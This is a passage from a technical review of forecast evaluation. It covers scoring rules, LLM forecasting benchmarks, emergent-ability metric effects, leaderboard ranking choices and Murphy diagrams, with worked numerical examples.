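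The logarithmic score, another popular choice, penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly consistent for the true probability, but its penalty grows much faster as a mistake becomes more confident. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log penalty is 4.6. A forecast of 0.1% barely raises the Brier score, to 0.998, but raises the log penalty to 6.9.

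Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether this matters in training. They started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and trained five versions by reinforcement learning on 7,076 questions about news events. The versions differed only in the score they received as a reward, and all five scores reward reporting the true probability. The team then tested them on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved to yes. I have turned the log score into a penalty here, so lower is better in every column:

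| Version | Brier score | Log penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Brier score | **0.1648** | 0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Trained on log score | 0.1653 | **0.5132** | **0.0434** |
| Before training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Each trained version did best on the score used to train it. The margins between them are tiny, and the main comparison rests on one training run per score, so their ranking is weak evidence. Their gain over the untrained model is much clearer. Always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204.

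### What forecasting benchmarks score in 2026

The Brier score is the standard for yes-or-no questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses it on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares each result with base rates. *Foresight Arena* (2026) adds a score relative to the market's price and estimates that even a good agent's advantage over a busy market would be only about 0.01 to 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that reports Brier score, calibration and the return a model would have earned by betting on its forecasts.

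Returns and Brier scores can rank models differently. Suppose an event has a true probability of 65%, and a "yes" contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, costs 60 cents. One model forecasts 59% and another forecasts 95%. The first has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.231 versus 0.318. But its forecast is below the price, so it buys "no" for 40 cents and loses 5 cents on average. The second buys "yes" and gains 5 cents on average. With bets of a fixed size, a forecast affects the return only by being above or below the price.

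Few of these benchmarks require forecasts of quantities. In May 2026, *Is Capability a Liability* criticised existing language-model benchmarks for using only yes-or-no or threshold scores. ForecastBench-Sim, which uses simulated strategy games, is an exception.

The difference between scoring a yes-or-no probability and scoring a quantile matters most for quantities that grow quickly and then stop. Suppose a region has 100 measles cases, and two models both give a 90% chance that there will be more than 100 in five months. One puts its 90% quantile at 500 cases and the other at 50,000. The outcome is 300. Both models get a Brier score of 0.01 on the yes-or-no question, but the pinball loss for the 90% quantile is 20 for the first and 4,970 for the second.

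This pattern caused the reversed rankings in *Is Capability a Liability*, described earlier. On the game questions where declines were common, Merrill, Lee and Karger computed both scores from the same forecasts by 28 models. At the longest horizon, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its forecasting performance was +0.50 on the Brier score and −0.50 on CRPS. More capable models raised their 90% quantiles to follow the growth but barely changed their 10% quantiles. When growth stopped, their upper quantiles were far too high.

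In simulated epidemics, the correlation on CRPS was −0.62. It was +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash, so crashes alone don't cause the problem. On 1,339 real measles seasons from before the vaccine, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. Recognizing that a trend might end didn't always lead to a better forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a hyperinflation might end with a currency reform, then gave a median about seven million times too high.

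Three of their four real datasets contained a reversal by design, so the results can't show how often models fail this way. The influenza data showed no such effect. The newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger ones have come out since. Still, a benchmark with only one threshold per question would have missed the failure. Scoring several high thresholds would also catch it, since CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold.

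### Correct within a tolerance

Many tests of numeric answers accept any answer that is close enough to the true value. As with the tolerance used for the mode, the best answer is the midpoint of the interval, twice as wide as the tolerance, that is most likely to contain the true value. That midpoint may be a value that can't occur. For the shop that sells 10, 20 or 60 units with equal probability, the best answer with a tolerance of 5 is 15, which passes two times out of three. In the example at the start of this section, the greedy answer of 52 would pass 45% of the time, more often than the other three answers, but 21 would pass 55% of the time.

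A relative tolerance accepts a wider band of forecasts as the answer gets larger, so it can reward a different forecast than an absolute tolerance does. For the lognormal quantity with a median of 1.00 and a mode of 0.37, a very small absolute tolerance rewards a forecast close to the mode, while a tolerance of 10% of the outcome rewards one very close to the median.

Tolerance also distorts progress. Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and each new version halves their spread:

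| Standard deviation of errors | MAE | Within 5 | Within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.0 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 38% | 8% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 68% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 95% | 31% |

Each version improves on the last by the same factor. With a tolerance of 5, the pass rate rises by 30 points between the second and third versions and can barely rise after the fourth. With a tolerance of 1, the first two versions look incapable, and the largest gains are still to come. The evaluator's choice of tolerance therefore determines when the model appears to become able to do the task.

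### Abilities that appear suddenly

The same effect is central to a long argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a standard example, three-digit addition, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Some safety researchers worry that dangerous abilities could also appear without warning.

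Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric often creates the jump. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. If each of $L$ tokens is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$. For a five-token answer:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
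|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

Steady improvement in accuracy on single tokens looks like a sudden jump when whole answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent, but the curve calculated by assuming independence resembles the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's outputs on multiplication and addition by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, and performance improved smoothly with model size. On a larger test set, the small models' accuracy was above chance rather than zero. A model that gets each token right independently with probability 0.3 gets 0.24% of five-token answers right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test 78% of the time.

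They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability. When they replaced that grade with the Brier score for one family of models, the jumps in performance disappeared.

The most direct test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was to create a jump in measured ability on purpose. As networks trained to compress and reconstruct images grew larger, their squared error fell smoothly. But a tolerance score, the share of images whose error was below a cutoff, made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly at some cutoffs.

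None of this shows that language models can't have emergent abilities, and Schaeffer and colleagues say so. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also object to the replacement metric. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is one token edit away but wrong by 7,000. They are right that token edits are a poor measure of arithmetic, and for somebody who needs correct sums, the rise from 1% to 80% is real and important however accuracy on single tokens changes. The smooth metric gives a better chance of predicting that rise.

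### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Some jumps in performance remain when researchers change the metric. Berti and colleagues point to modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where scores that give partial credit also rose sharply.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, all three models stayed at about 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The probability they gave to the correct option, a measure with no threshold, followed the same pattern. Because the improvement was gradual, this is better evidence that it starts at a particular loss than that ability jumps suddenly.

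Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which improved even before the threshold. This needn't mean that the models were learning the material, because a model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less sure of its guesses. With four options and the squared errors summed over them, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

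Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the size of the jump also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the seed, and tested them on adding numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs split into those that could do this and those that couldn't, so a single series of runs could look smooth or sudden depending on which group each run landed in.

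Here too, the choice of summary statistic affects whether progress looks gradual or sudden. Suppose every run scores either 0% or 90%, and the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The mean score rises steadily from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, but the most common score jumps from 0% at the first two sizes to 90% at the last two. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

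The team also reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in 80 different ways and continued training each copy on news text with 10% exam questions mixed in. Some copies stayed near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others did at least as well as guessing. The two groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a smooth metric, the loss on the correct answers. A larger version of the model ended up in the better group every time.

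Resetting a few layers takes less compute than training from scratch but only approximates it, so it is unclear how much the largest models vary between runs. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of models on public leaderboards that found no sharp jumps on any of twelve benchmarks, but averaging over many models could hide jumps in individual ones, just as averaging over seeds does. A company that trains one very large model can't tell from a smooth average which group that model will land in.

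## Combining errors across many series into one ranking

After choosing MAE or MSE, evaluators still have to combine thousands of scores, from series as different as electricity demand and shampoo sales, into one ranking. They have to put the errors on a common scale, decide what counts as a series, and choose which kind of average to use. In current benchmarks, these decisions sometimes change the rankings as much as switching metrics does.

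### Putting errors on one scale

When raw errors are added up, the largest series dominate the ranking. Suppose one product sells 2,000 units a month and the forecast misses by 200, while another sells 30 and the forecast misses by 30. WAPE is 230/2,030, or 11%, although the forecast for the small product is off by 100%. That is fair if every unit of error costs the same, but it is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts in general. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) therefore score point forecasts on MASE, which lets small and large series count alike, and publish WAPE only as a supplement.

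Scaled errors can become very large when the denominator is close to zero. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods on data from 2026. One of their 47 electricity series recorded hydropower in a part of Denmark that has none. That series raised the average MASE of two neural networks to about a million, but the paper's conclusion from average ranks was the same with or without it. The two authors then dropped every series with fewer than three distinct past values. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026), a live benchmark of activity on 400 popular GitHub repositories, instead divides each score by the score of an all-zero forecast or by the 10th percentile of the positive all-zero scores, whichever is larger.

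The order of averaging errors and dividing them by a baseline's also matters. Suppose a wind-power model misses by 3 MW on a calm day, when the baseline misses by 1 MW, and by 50 MW on a windy day, when the baseline misses by 100 MW. The two ratios are 3 and 0.5, which average 1.75, so the model looks much worse than the baseline. Adding up the errors before dividing gives 53/101, or 0.52, so the model looks better. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a live benchmark for European power markets, pools the errors of each series before dividing. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* likewise adds up each model's MASE over all the windows of a dataset before dividing by the baseline's total.

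Dividing each day's error by the baseline's error on that day also changes the optimal forecast, because the baseline's error depends on the outcome. By Gneiting's theorem on weighted metrics, outcomes close to the baseline's forecast get a very large weight. For the shop that sells 10, 20 or 60 units, dividing each squared error by that of a baseline forecast of 25 lowers the optimal forecast from 30 to 19.7.

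Methods' scaled scores are comparable only if they use the same denominator. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) report that they mistakenly divided one method's root mean squared error by the baseline's MAE and every other method's by the baseline's root mean squared error. MAE is never larger than root mean squared error, so the smaller denominator raised the method's score and made it look substantially worse than the forecast it was meant to replace. With the right denominator, its error was 23.5% lower than that forecast's.

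### Means, medians and ranks

Here are two invented models on four series. Each number is the model's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error, and the better result in each summary row is in bold:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Series 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Series 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Series 4 | 2.60 | 1.10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.10 | **0.95** |
| Geometric mean | **0.86** | 0.94 |
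| Median | **0.65** | 0.95 |
| Average rank | **1.25** | 1.75 |

Model A is clearly better on three series and terrible on the fourth. The arithmetic mean puts it behind Model B and even behind the baseline. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four ratios and takes the fourth root, puts it 14% ahead of the baseline. Both summaries are valid, but they suit different uses. Someone who will use the model on all four series, where errors matter about equally on each, should worry about the ratio of 2.60 on the fourth, while someone who wants to know how the model does on a typical series may not need to.

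The main reason to use a geometric mean is that the ranking doesn't depend on which model's errors serve as the baseline for the ratios. Suppose Model C misses by 10 on one series and 20 on another, and Model D misses by 20 and 10. With C as the baseline, D's ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so D looks 25% worse. With D as the baseline, C looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 with either baseline. Shchur and colleagues use it for this reason.

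But the money an error costs depends on its size in units. Halving an error of 10 removes 5 units and doubling it adds 10, yet the geometric mean treats the two changes as cancelling out. Very small errors also affect it strongly, and a single error of zero makes the whole mean zero. If each series had only one outcome, the shop's forecaster could gain a lot by naming a number that might be exactly right, even if that made her other errors larger. Shchur and colleagues limit this effect by raising any ratio below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering any ratio above 100 to 100.

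Average ranks ignore the size of the errors, which can undo the choice of metric. For a single outcome, squared error and absolute error always put two forecasts in the same order, so a table of ranks is identical under both. The median then tends to win. In the shop, the median of 20 is closer to the outcome than the mean of 30 on the two days in three when sales are 10 or 20, so it usually ranks higher even if the evaluator has chosen squared error. Averaging the errors over many outcomes for each series before ranking restores the difference between the metrics.

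### The same models under different rules

In *QUITOBENCH*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 series of computer traffic from the payment platform Alipay, each in 18 set-ups. Five were neural networks they trained on this kind of data to minimize MSE, three were foundation models used without further training, and two were simple baselines. They ranked the models on every series in every set-up and averaged the ranks.

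The orderings under MAE and MSE had a rank correlation of 0.733. The two metrics named the same best model in 54.4% of cases, where a case is one series in one set-up. Xue and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the metric, and for their headline result that's true, since CrossFormer came first under both. The places in between moved a lot. The table adds a column they don't use for their ranking, the order of the models on the plain average of MAE:

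| Model | Type | Average MAE rank | Plain mean of MAE | Average MSE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Network trained on MSE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Network trained on MSE | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Network trained on MSE | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Network trained on MSE | 7 | 4 | 4 |
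| DLinear | Network trained on MSE | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Baseline | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Replacing ranks with a plain mean or replacing MAE with MSE was enough on its own to move Chronos-2 from second to fifth.

The two moves probably have different causes. When the ranking switches from MAE to MSE, the five networks keep their order among themselves, and so do the three foundation models, so every swap is between a network and a foundation model. Training explains this split by model type, because the networks learned to forecast the mean, while foundation models like these usually report something close to the median. Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to MSE's sensitivity to large errors, but that alone doesn't explain the split.

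The difference between the rank and plain-mean results has more to do with the amount of history. With only 96 past values, the foundation models had an average MAE of 0.455 and the networks 0.343. With 576 or more, the foundation models were ahead, at 0.250 to 0.296. Ranks count each of these comparisons equally, which helps the foundation models. The plain mean gives more weight to the short histories, where errors are larger and the gap is wider.

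A plain mean of MSE would have been worse. Xue and colleagues sorted the series into eight groups by trend, seasonality and predictability. In the group with a strong trend but little seasonality or predictability, the models' MSE ranged from 565 to 1,208. In the other seven groups, it never exceeded 15. A plain mean across the eight groups would put TimesFM-2.5 first, although it came sixth on average MSE rank, because that one group contributes about 97% of its total.

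Agreement between the two metrics also varied by group. The correlation between the MAE and MSE orderings was 0.976 for series with a strong trend, little seasonality and high predictability, but 0.442 for series with a strong trend and strong seasonality that were otherwise hard to predict. With only ten models, the second figure is very uncertain and could easily be due to chance.

*Impermanent* shows larger changes in ranking because it compares MASE, which scores a point forecast, with CRPS, which scores a whole distribution. In results up to 12 February 2026, the seasonal naive forecast had the fifth-best average rank of 11 models on MASE (5.39) but the worst on CRPS (9.50), because its point forecasts were reasonable and its quantiles were bad. TiRex had the best average rank on MASE, at 2.94 to TimesFM's 2.98, but TimesFM was far ahead on CRPS, at 2.04 to TiRex's 4.22.

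The choice of average also mattered here. TimesFM had a lower median MASE than TiRex (0.609 against 0.757), but TiRex had the better average rank on the same metric. On CRPS, two classical statistical methods had better medians than Chronos but worse average ranks. Even TimesFM's median CRPS was 1.055, slightly worse than always forecasting zero, which is easy to miss when looking only at ranks.

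### How small a difference a leaderboard can detect

GIFT-Eval's leaderboard sorts models by their average MASE rank over 97 tasks. These tasks come from only 28 datasets, some of which supply eight tasks with different sampling frequencies and horizons. A model that does well on one task from a dataset tends to do well on the others, so the 97 tasks provide much less evidence than 97 separate datasets would.

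*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) defines a leaderboard's resolution as the smallest true difference between two models that a standard significance test would detect 80% of the time, treating each dataset as one piece of evidence. On 7 September 2026, GIFT-Eval's resolution was 6.8 rank places, while neighbours in its top ten were typically 0.91 places apart. The whole top ten spanned 11 places, less than twice the resolution. Detecting the typical gap would take about 48 times as many datasets.

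After Sikder and Pillutla corrected for making nine comparisons, none of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten differed significantly. Adding entries made neighbours even harder to separate. By 13 November, with 170 entries on the leaderboard, neighbours were 0.48 places apart and the resolution had grown to 17.3 places.

Sikder and Pillutla ran the same analysis on five other leaderboards. On four of them, including *fev-bench*, the resolution was 3.6 to 19 times the typical gap between neighbours. The exception was BOOM, where they could distinguish all nine neighbouring pairs by counting each of the 2,554 series as a separate source of evidence. When they grouped the series into 23 domains, they could distinguish only five.

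Researchers differ in which tasks they treat as independent. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) groups GIFT-Eval's tasks by dataset and sampling frequency, which gives 55 groups, compared with 28 when grouping by dataset alone. Shchur and colleagues resample individual tasks when they compute confidence intervals for *fev-bench*, but they avoid reusing a dataset at several horizons. Grouping by dataset seems safer for GIFT-Eval, because in Sikder and Pillutla's simulations, methods that treated related tasks as independent often found differences that weren't there.

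An average rank depends on which other models are in the competition, so adding models can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose Model E beats Model F on one series and F beats E on two others. F has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Then two new models enter, ranking between E and F on the first series and below both on the other two. F's rank on the first series drops from 2 to 4, which raises its average to 2.00. E is now ahead at 1.67, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

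Sikder and Pillutla checked the version histories of four leaderboards for changes in the order of models that nobody had rerun. Rules based on comparisons with other entries reversed 43 pairs of such models in the top ten, in 31 of 226 updates. Twenty of these reversals were on GIFT-Eval. When three new systems arrived on 7 September 2026, the average ranks of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent went from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, which reversed their order. The differences between the models are tiny, but readers can't see that from a press release that reports only "fourth place".

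The geometric mean reversed no pairs, and it can't, because each model's score depends only on its own errors and a fixed baseline. The win rate in *fev-bench* is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. It has the same weakness as average rank, and Shchur and colleagues also publish a geometric-mean score.

The geometric mean also has drawbacks. Because ratios are unbounded, unlike ranks, one unusual dataset can decide a comparison. In 28 of the 45 pairs within GIFT-Eval's top ten, a single dataset accounted for more than half of the variance under the geometric mean, most often a solar power dataset that contributes eight tasks. Under average rank, this happened in 3 pairs. The standard significance tests were also unreliable under the geometric mean, finding a difference about 16% of the time when there was none, instead of 5%.

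The two rules also give different results at the top of the leaderboard. Under average rank, only two entries were statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Under the geometric mean, 15 or 16 were, depending on the test, including TimesFM-3. One entry was 43rd by average rank and 7th by geometric mean. A company choosing a model from this leaderboard therefore can't rely on the ordering alone.

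### One total or 1,887 customers

Changing the unit of analysis produces the largest reversal in this section. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site jobs, and they forecast the monthly value of completed work. Their live system had long used a simple baseline, the value from the same month last year adjusted for recent momentum. They compared this baseline with newer methods, including six foundation models.

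On the total for the whole market, the baseline came second of 19 methods, and no other method was significantly better. On the 1,887 individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The total is smooth because customers' ups and downs cancel out. It moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Last year's value therefore predicts the total well but most individual customers' spending poorly.

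The two comparisons differed in other ways, including the metric. Islam and Mohammed ranked methods by WAPE on the total and by average RMSSE on the customers. When they ranked the total by RMSSE too, the baseline moved up from second to first, so the choice of metric didn't cause the reversal. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and the same eight starting dates, the baseline was second on the total and 17th on the customers. Weighting customers by how much they spend moved the baseline only from 23rd to 20th of 25 in the customer ranking.

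The significance test is less convincing. It pooled 126 errors for the total and 66,068 for the customers, so it was bound to find more differences among customers. The finding that "no method is significantly better" on the total partly reflects a lack of data. The change in the rankings doesn't have this problem.

They also grouped customers by size and scored the forecasts of each group's total. With one group, the baseline ranked second of 19 on WAPE. It fell to 14th with five groups of more than a thousand customers each, and to 16th with 625 groups. Most of the fall came from the first split, which is less surprising given that the big customers all went into one group. When they assigned customers to groups at random, the baseline fell more gradually (2nd, 6th, 10th, 15th and 16th).

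The result also holds on public data, but more strongly on some datasets than others. On the Walmart sales data from the M5 competition, a baseline of the same kind ranked first of seven methods on total sales but last on the 30,449 individual series, where all six other methods were significantly better. On Australian tourism data, where even the small series are smooth, it also went from first to last, but only one other method was significantly better.

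A finance team that needs next quarter's revenue can keep the baseline, but an account manager who wants to know which customer is about to cut spending shouldn't. A leaderboard that covers only aggregate series or only individual ones will mislead one of them, and leaderboards for foundation models mostly score individual series.

### Why some studies find that the metric hardly matters

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) reviewed the common measures and tested how much the choice among them changes the relative ranking of forecasting methods. Its large empirical comparison of average ranked accuracy found only small discrepancies, especially between measures of the same kind, such as two scaled or two percentage measures. This is good evidence that rankings don't all depend on the choice of metric, and it fits much of what newer benchmarks show.

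Metrics can agree in one study and disagree in another because the conditions differ. They tend to agree when the models differ greatly in skill. In *QuitoBench*, the two baselines had more than twice the MAE of the best models and came last under every ranking rule. Metrics also tend to agree when all the models forecast the same summary of their distributions. In *QuitoBench*, MAE and MSE agreed within each type of model for this reason.

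The effect of choosing the mean or the median also depends on the data. The choice makes little difference when outcomes are roughly symmetric, and it barely mattered on most processes in the TimesFM-3 simulation. Islam and Mohammed found a similar dependence on the data when they compared rankings on point forecasts with rankings on prediction intervals. The rank correlation was 0.61 among customers with smooth demand and 0.02 among customers with intermittent demand. On the M5 data, with fewer and more similar methods, it was 0.89 overall and 0.68 for intermittent products.

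Average ranks, which ignore the size of the misses, may themselves hide some of the disagreement.

Two rankings of the same models can differ little overall and still have different winners. With ten models, swapping first and second place leaves a rank correlation of 0.99. That difference matters little to a researcher who wants to know which families of methods are generally good. But a company that will deploy only one model, or a developer who wants to announce a record, needs to know which model is first, and the correlation barely reflects a swap at the top.

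## Testing whether a ranking survives another metric

Naming the functional doesn't settle a ranking, because metrics that all reward the mean can disagree about imperfect forecasters. Suppose one product sells 1 unit a day on average and another sells 10. Forecaster A says 1 and 12, and forecaster B says 2 and 10, so each is exactly right about one product. The table shows how much worse than the true means each of them can expect to score, added over both products, with the lower value in bold:

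| Metric | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | **1** |
| Poisson deviance | **0.35** | 0.61 |
| QLIKE | **0.016** | 0.193 |

B misses by 1 unit and A by 2, so B wins on squared error. But B's forecast for the slow product is double the true mean, while A's forecast for the fast one is only 20% too high. QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value, so A wins on QLIKE. Poisson deviance lies between QLIKE and squared error.

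Rankings can also change with the metric in real comparisons. *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (2025) compared models that predict how much share prices will swing. The model that did best on QLIKE, beating the standard benchmark by 1.04% on average, was not among the four best on squared error.

Switching metrics is a fair test of a ranking only if the new metric rewards forecasting the same functional, such as the mean. *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2025) argues that a robust model should do well on all or most measures, but its list combines MSE and QLIKE, which reward forecasting the mean, with MAE and MAPE, which generally don't.

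### When consistent metrics must agree

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proved that the ranking on squared error holds under every metric that rewards the mean if three conditions are met:

- One forecaster knows everything the other knows, and something more.
- Both use models of the correct form, given what they know.
- Neither model has estimation error, the error that comes from fitting its parameters to limited data.

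The better-informed forecaster then wins on all of these metrics. Patton proved similar results for quantiles and for full distributions.

If any one condition fails, the ranking can depend on the metric even when no forecaster makes a mistake. In one of Patton's examples, an outcome moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. Separately, there is a 5% chance that a crisis lowers it by 5, and it contains some noise. One forecaster can predict only the regular movement, the other can predict only the crisis, and each correctly reports the mean given what she knows. The crisis forecaster has the lower MSE, 2.00 against 2.19. But her information matters mainly when the outcome is very low, so the other forecaster scores better on metrics that give more weight to high values.

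Patton also simulated flawed models. In one simulation, he fitted two models to 36 observations. The correct model used the last five values of a series, and a simpler one used only the last two. The correct model won on squared error, but the simpler one won on metrics that were strongly lopsided in either direction, because it had fewer parameters to estimate. AI models almost never meet Patton's conditions, since developers fit them to limited data and competitors train on different data.

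His results also show that MSE and MAE can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even when the distribution is symmetric and both metrics therefore reward the same forecast.

*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) gives a weaker condition for agreement, which applies when both forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the outcome averages 15 whenever she forecasts 15. The paper proves that one calibrated forecaster does at least as well as another on every metric for the mean exactly when her forecasts are more spread out, meaning that every convex function has at least as high an average over them as over the other's. Suppose two people have to predict the total of four dice. One has seen two of the dice, the other has seen one of the remaining two, and each forecasts the expected total given what they have seen. Neither knows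 everything the other knows, but both are calibrated and the first person's forecasts are more spread out, so the first wins on every metric for the mean. Without calibration, forecasts can be more spread out just because they contain more noise.

Recalibrating two models therefore doesn't guarantee that every metric will rank them the same way. The crisis forecaster and her rival are both calibrated, but neither's forecasts are more spread out in this sense. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) notes that, in practice, calibrated forecasts very rarely meet the condition for one to beat the other on every metric.

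### One threshold at a time

Infinitely many metrics reward the mean, so nobody can try them all. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, made the problem manageable by showing that every one of them is a weighted mix of very simple metrics, which they call elementary scores. Each elementary score belongs to one threshold $\theta$:

$$S_\theta(x,y)=\begin{cases}|y-\theta| & \text{if } \min(x,y)\le\theta<\max(x,y)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

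Suppose a trader can pay a fee of $\theta$ dollars for a market stall that will bring in $y$ dollars. She pays if her forecast $x$ is above the fee. If the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of the fee, she makes the right decision and the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the amount she loses on the stall or the profit she misses.

For the smooth metrics in Savage's family, the mix is

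$$S(x,y)=\int S_\theta(x,y)\,\phi''(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $\phi''$ is the second derivative of the curve $\phi$ that defines the metric. It shows how much the metric cares about each fee:

| Metric | Weight on threshold $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 |
| Poisson deviance | $2/\theta$ |
| QLIKE | $1/\theta^2$ |
| Threshold-weighted MSE, used for weather records | 2 above the record, 0 below it |

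These weights explain the opening example. B's mistake leads to a wrong decision only for fees between 1 and 2, and A's only for fees between 10 and 12. Squared error gives all fees the same weight. Poisson deviance gives a fee of 1.5 about seven times the weight of a fee of 11, and QLIKE about 54 times the weight.

Quantiles work the same way, except that the penalty for a wrong decision is fixed, as in a bet on whether the outcome will exceed $\theta$. For the $\alpha$ quantile, the elementary score is $1-\alpha$ if the forecast is above the threshold and the outcome isn't, and $\alpha$ in the opposite case. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the pinball loss. Taggart proved a similar result for Huber loss.

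For yes-or-no events, the threshold is the probability at which it becomes worthwhile to act, such as by cancelling an outdoor concert because of rain. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold $\theta$ by $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is about 25 times as high at 1% as at 50%. A developer whose users act on small risks may therefore prefer the log score.

### Drawing and reading a Murphy diagram

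A Murphy diagram plots each model's average elementary score, where lower is better, against the threshold. The area under a model's curve is half its MSE for mean forecasts and equals its pinball loss for quantile forecasts.

Suppose a stall brings in $3, $8 and $20 on three days. Model A forecast 4, 8 and 14, and model B forecast 8, 10 and 18. These are the trader's total losses from following each model at several fees:

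| Daily fee | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$0** | $2 |
| $7 | **$0** | $4 |
| $9 | **$0** | $1 |
| $12 | $0 | $0 |
| $15 | $5 | **$0** |
| $17 | $3 | **$0** |
| $19 | $1 | $1 |

At a fee of $7, if the trader follows model B, she goes to the stall on the first day, takes in $3 and loses $4. At a fee of $15, if she follows model A, she stays home on the third day and misses a profit of $5. Dividing these totals by three gives points on the two curves. The curves cross, so the ranking depends on the metric. Model B has the lower MSE (11.0 versus 12.3), but model A has the lower average Poisson deviance (0.85 versus 1.59).

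A model whose curve is never higher than another's scores at least as well on every metric for that functional, and forecasters say it dominates the other model. Model A would dominate a model that forecast 5, 9 and 13, because that model would miss by at least as much as model A each day, and never in the opposite direction.

To compare two curves for the mean across all thresholds, an evaluator only needs to compare them at each forecast value and just below it, because the difference between the curves is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values. For quantiles, the evaluator has to check the forecast values and the outcomes.

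Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for a published example of ten forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 world events. The data are artificial but resemble those from a real forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs had a dominant forecaster, and in the other 42 the winner depended on the metric.

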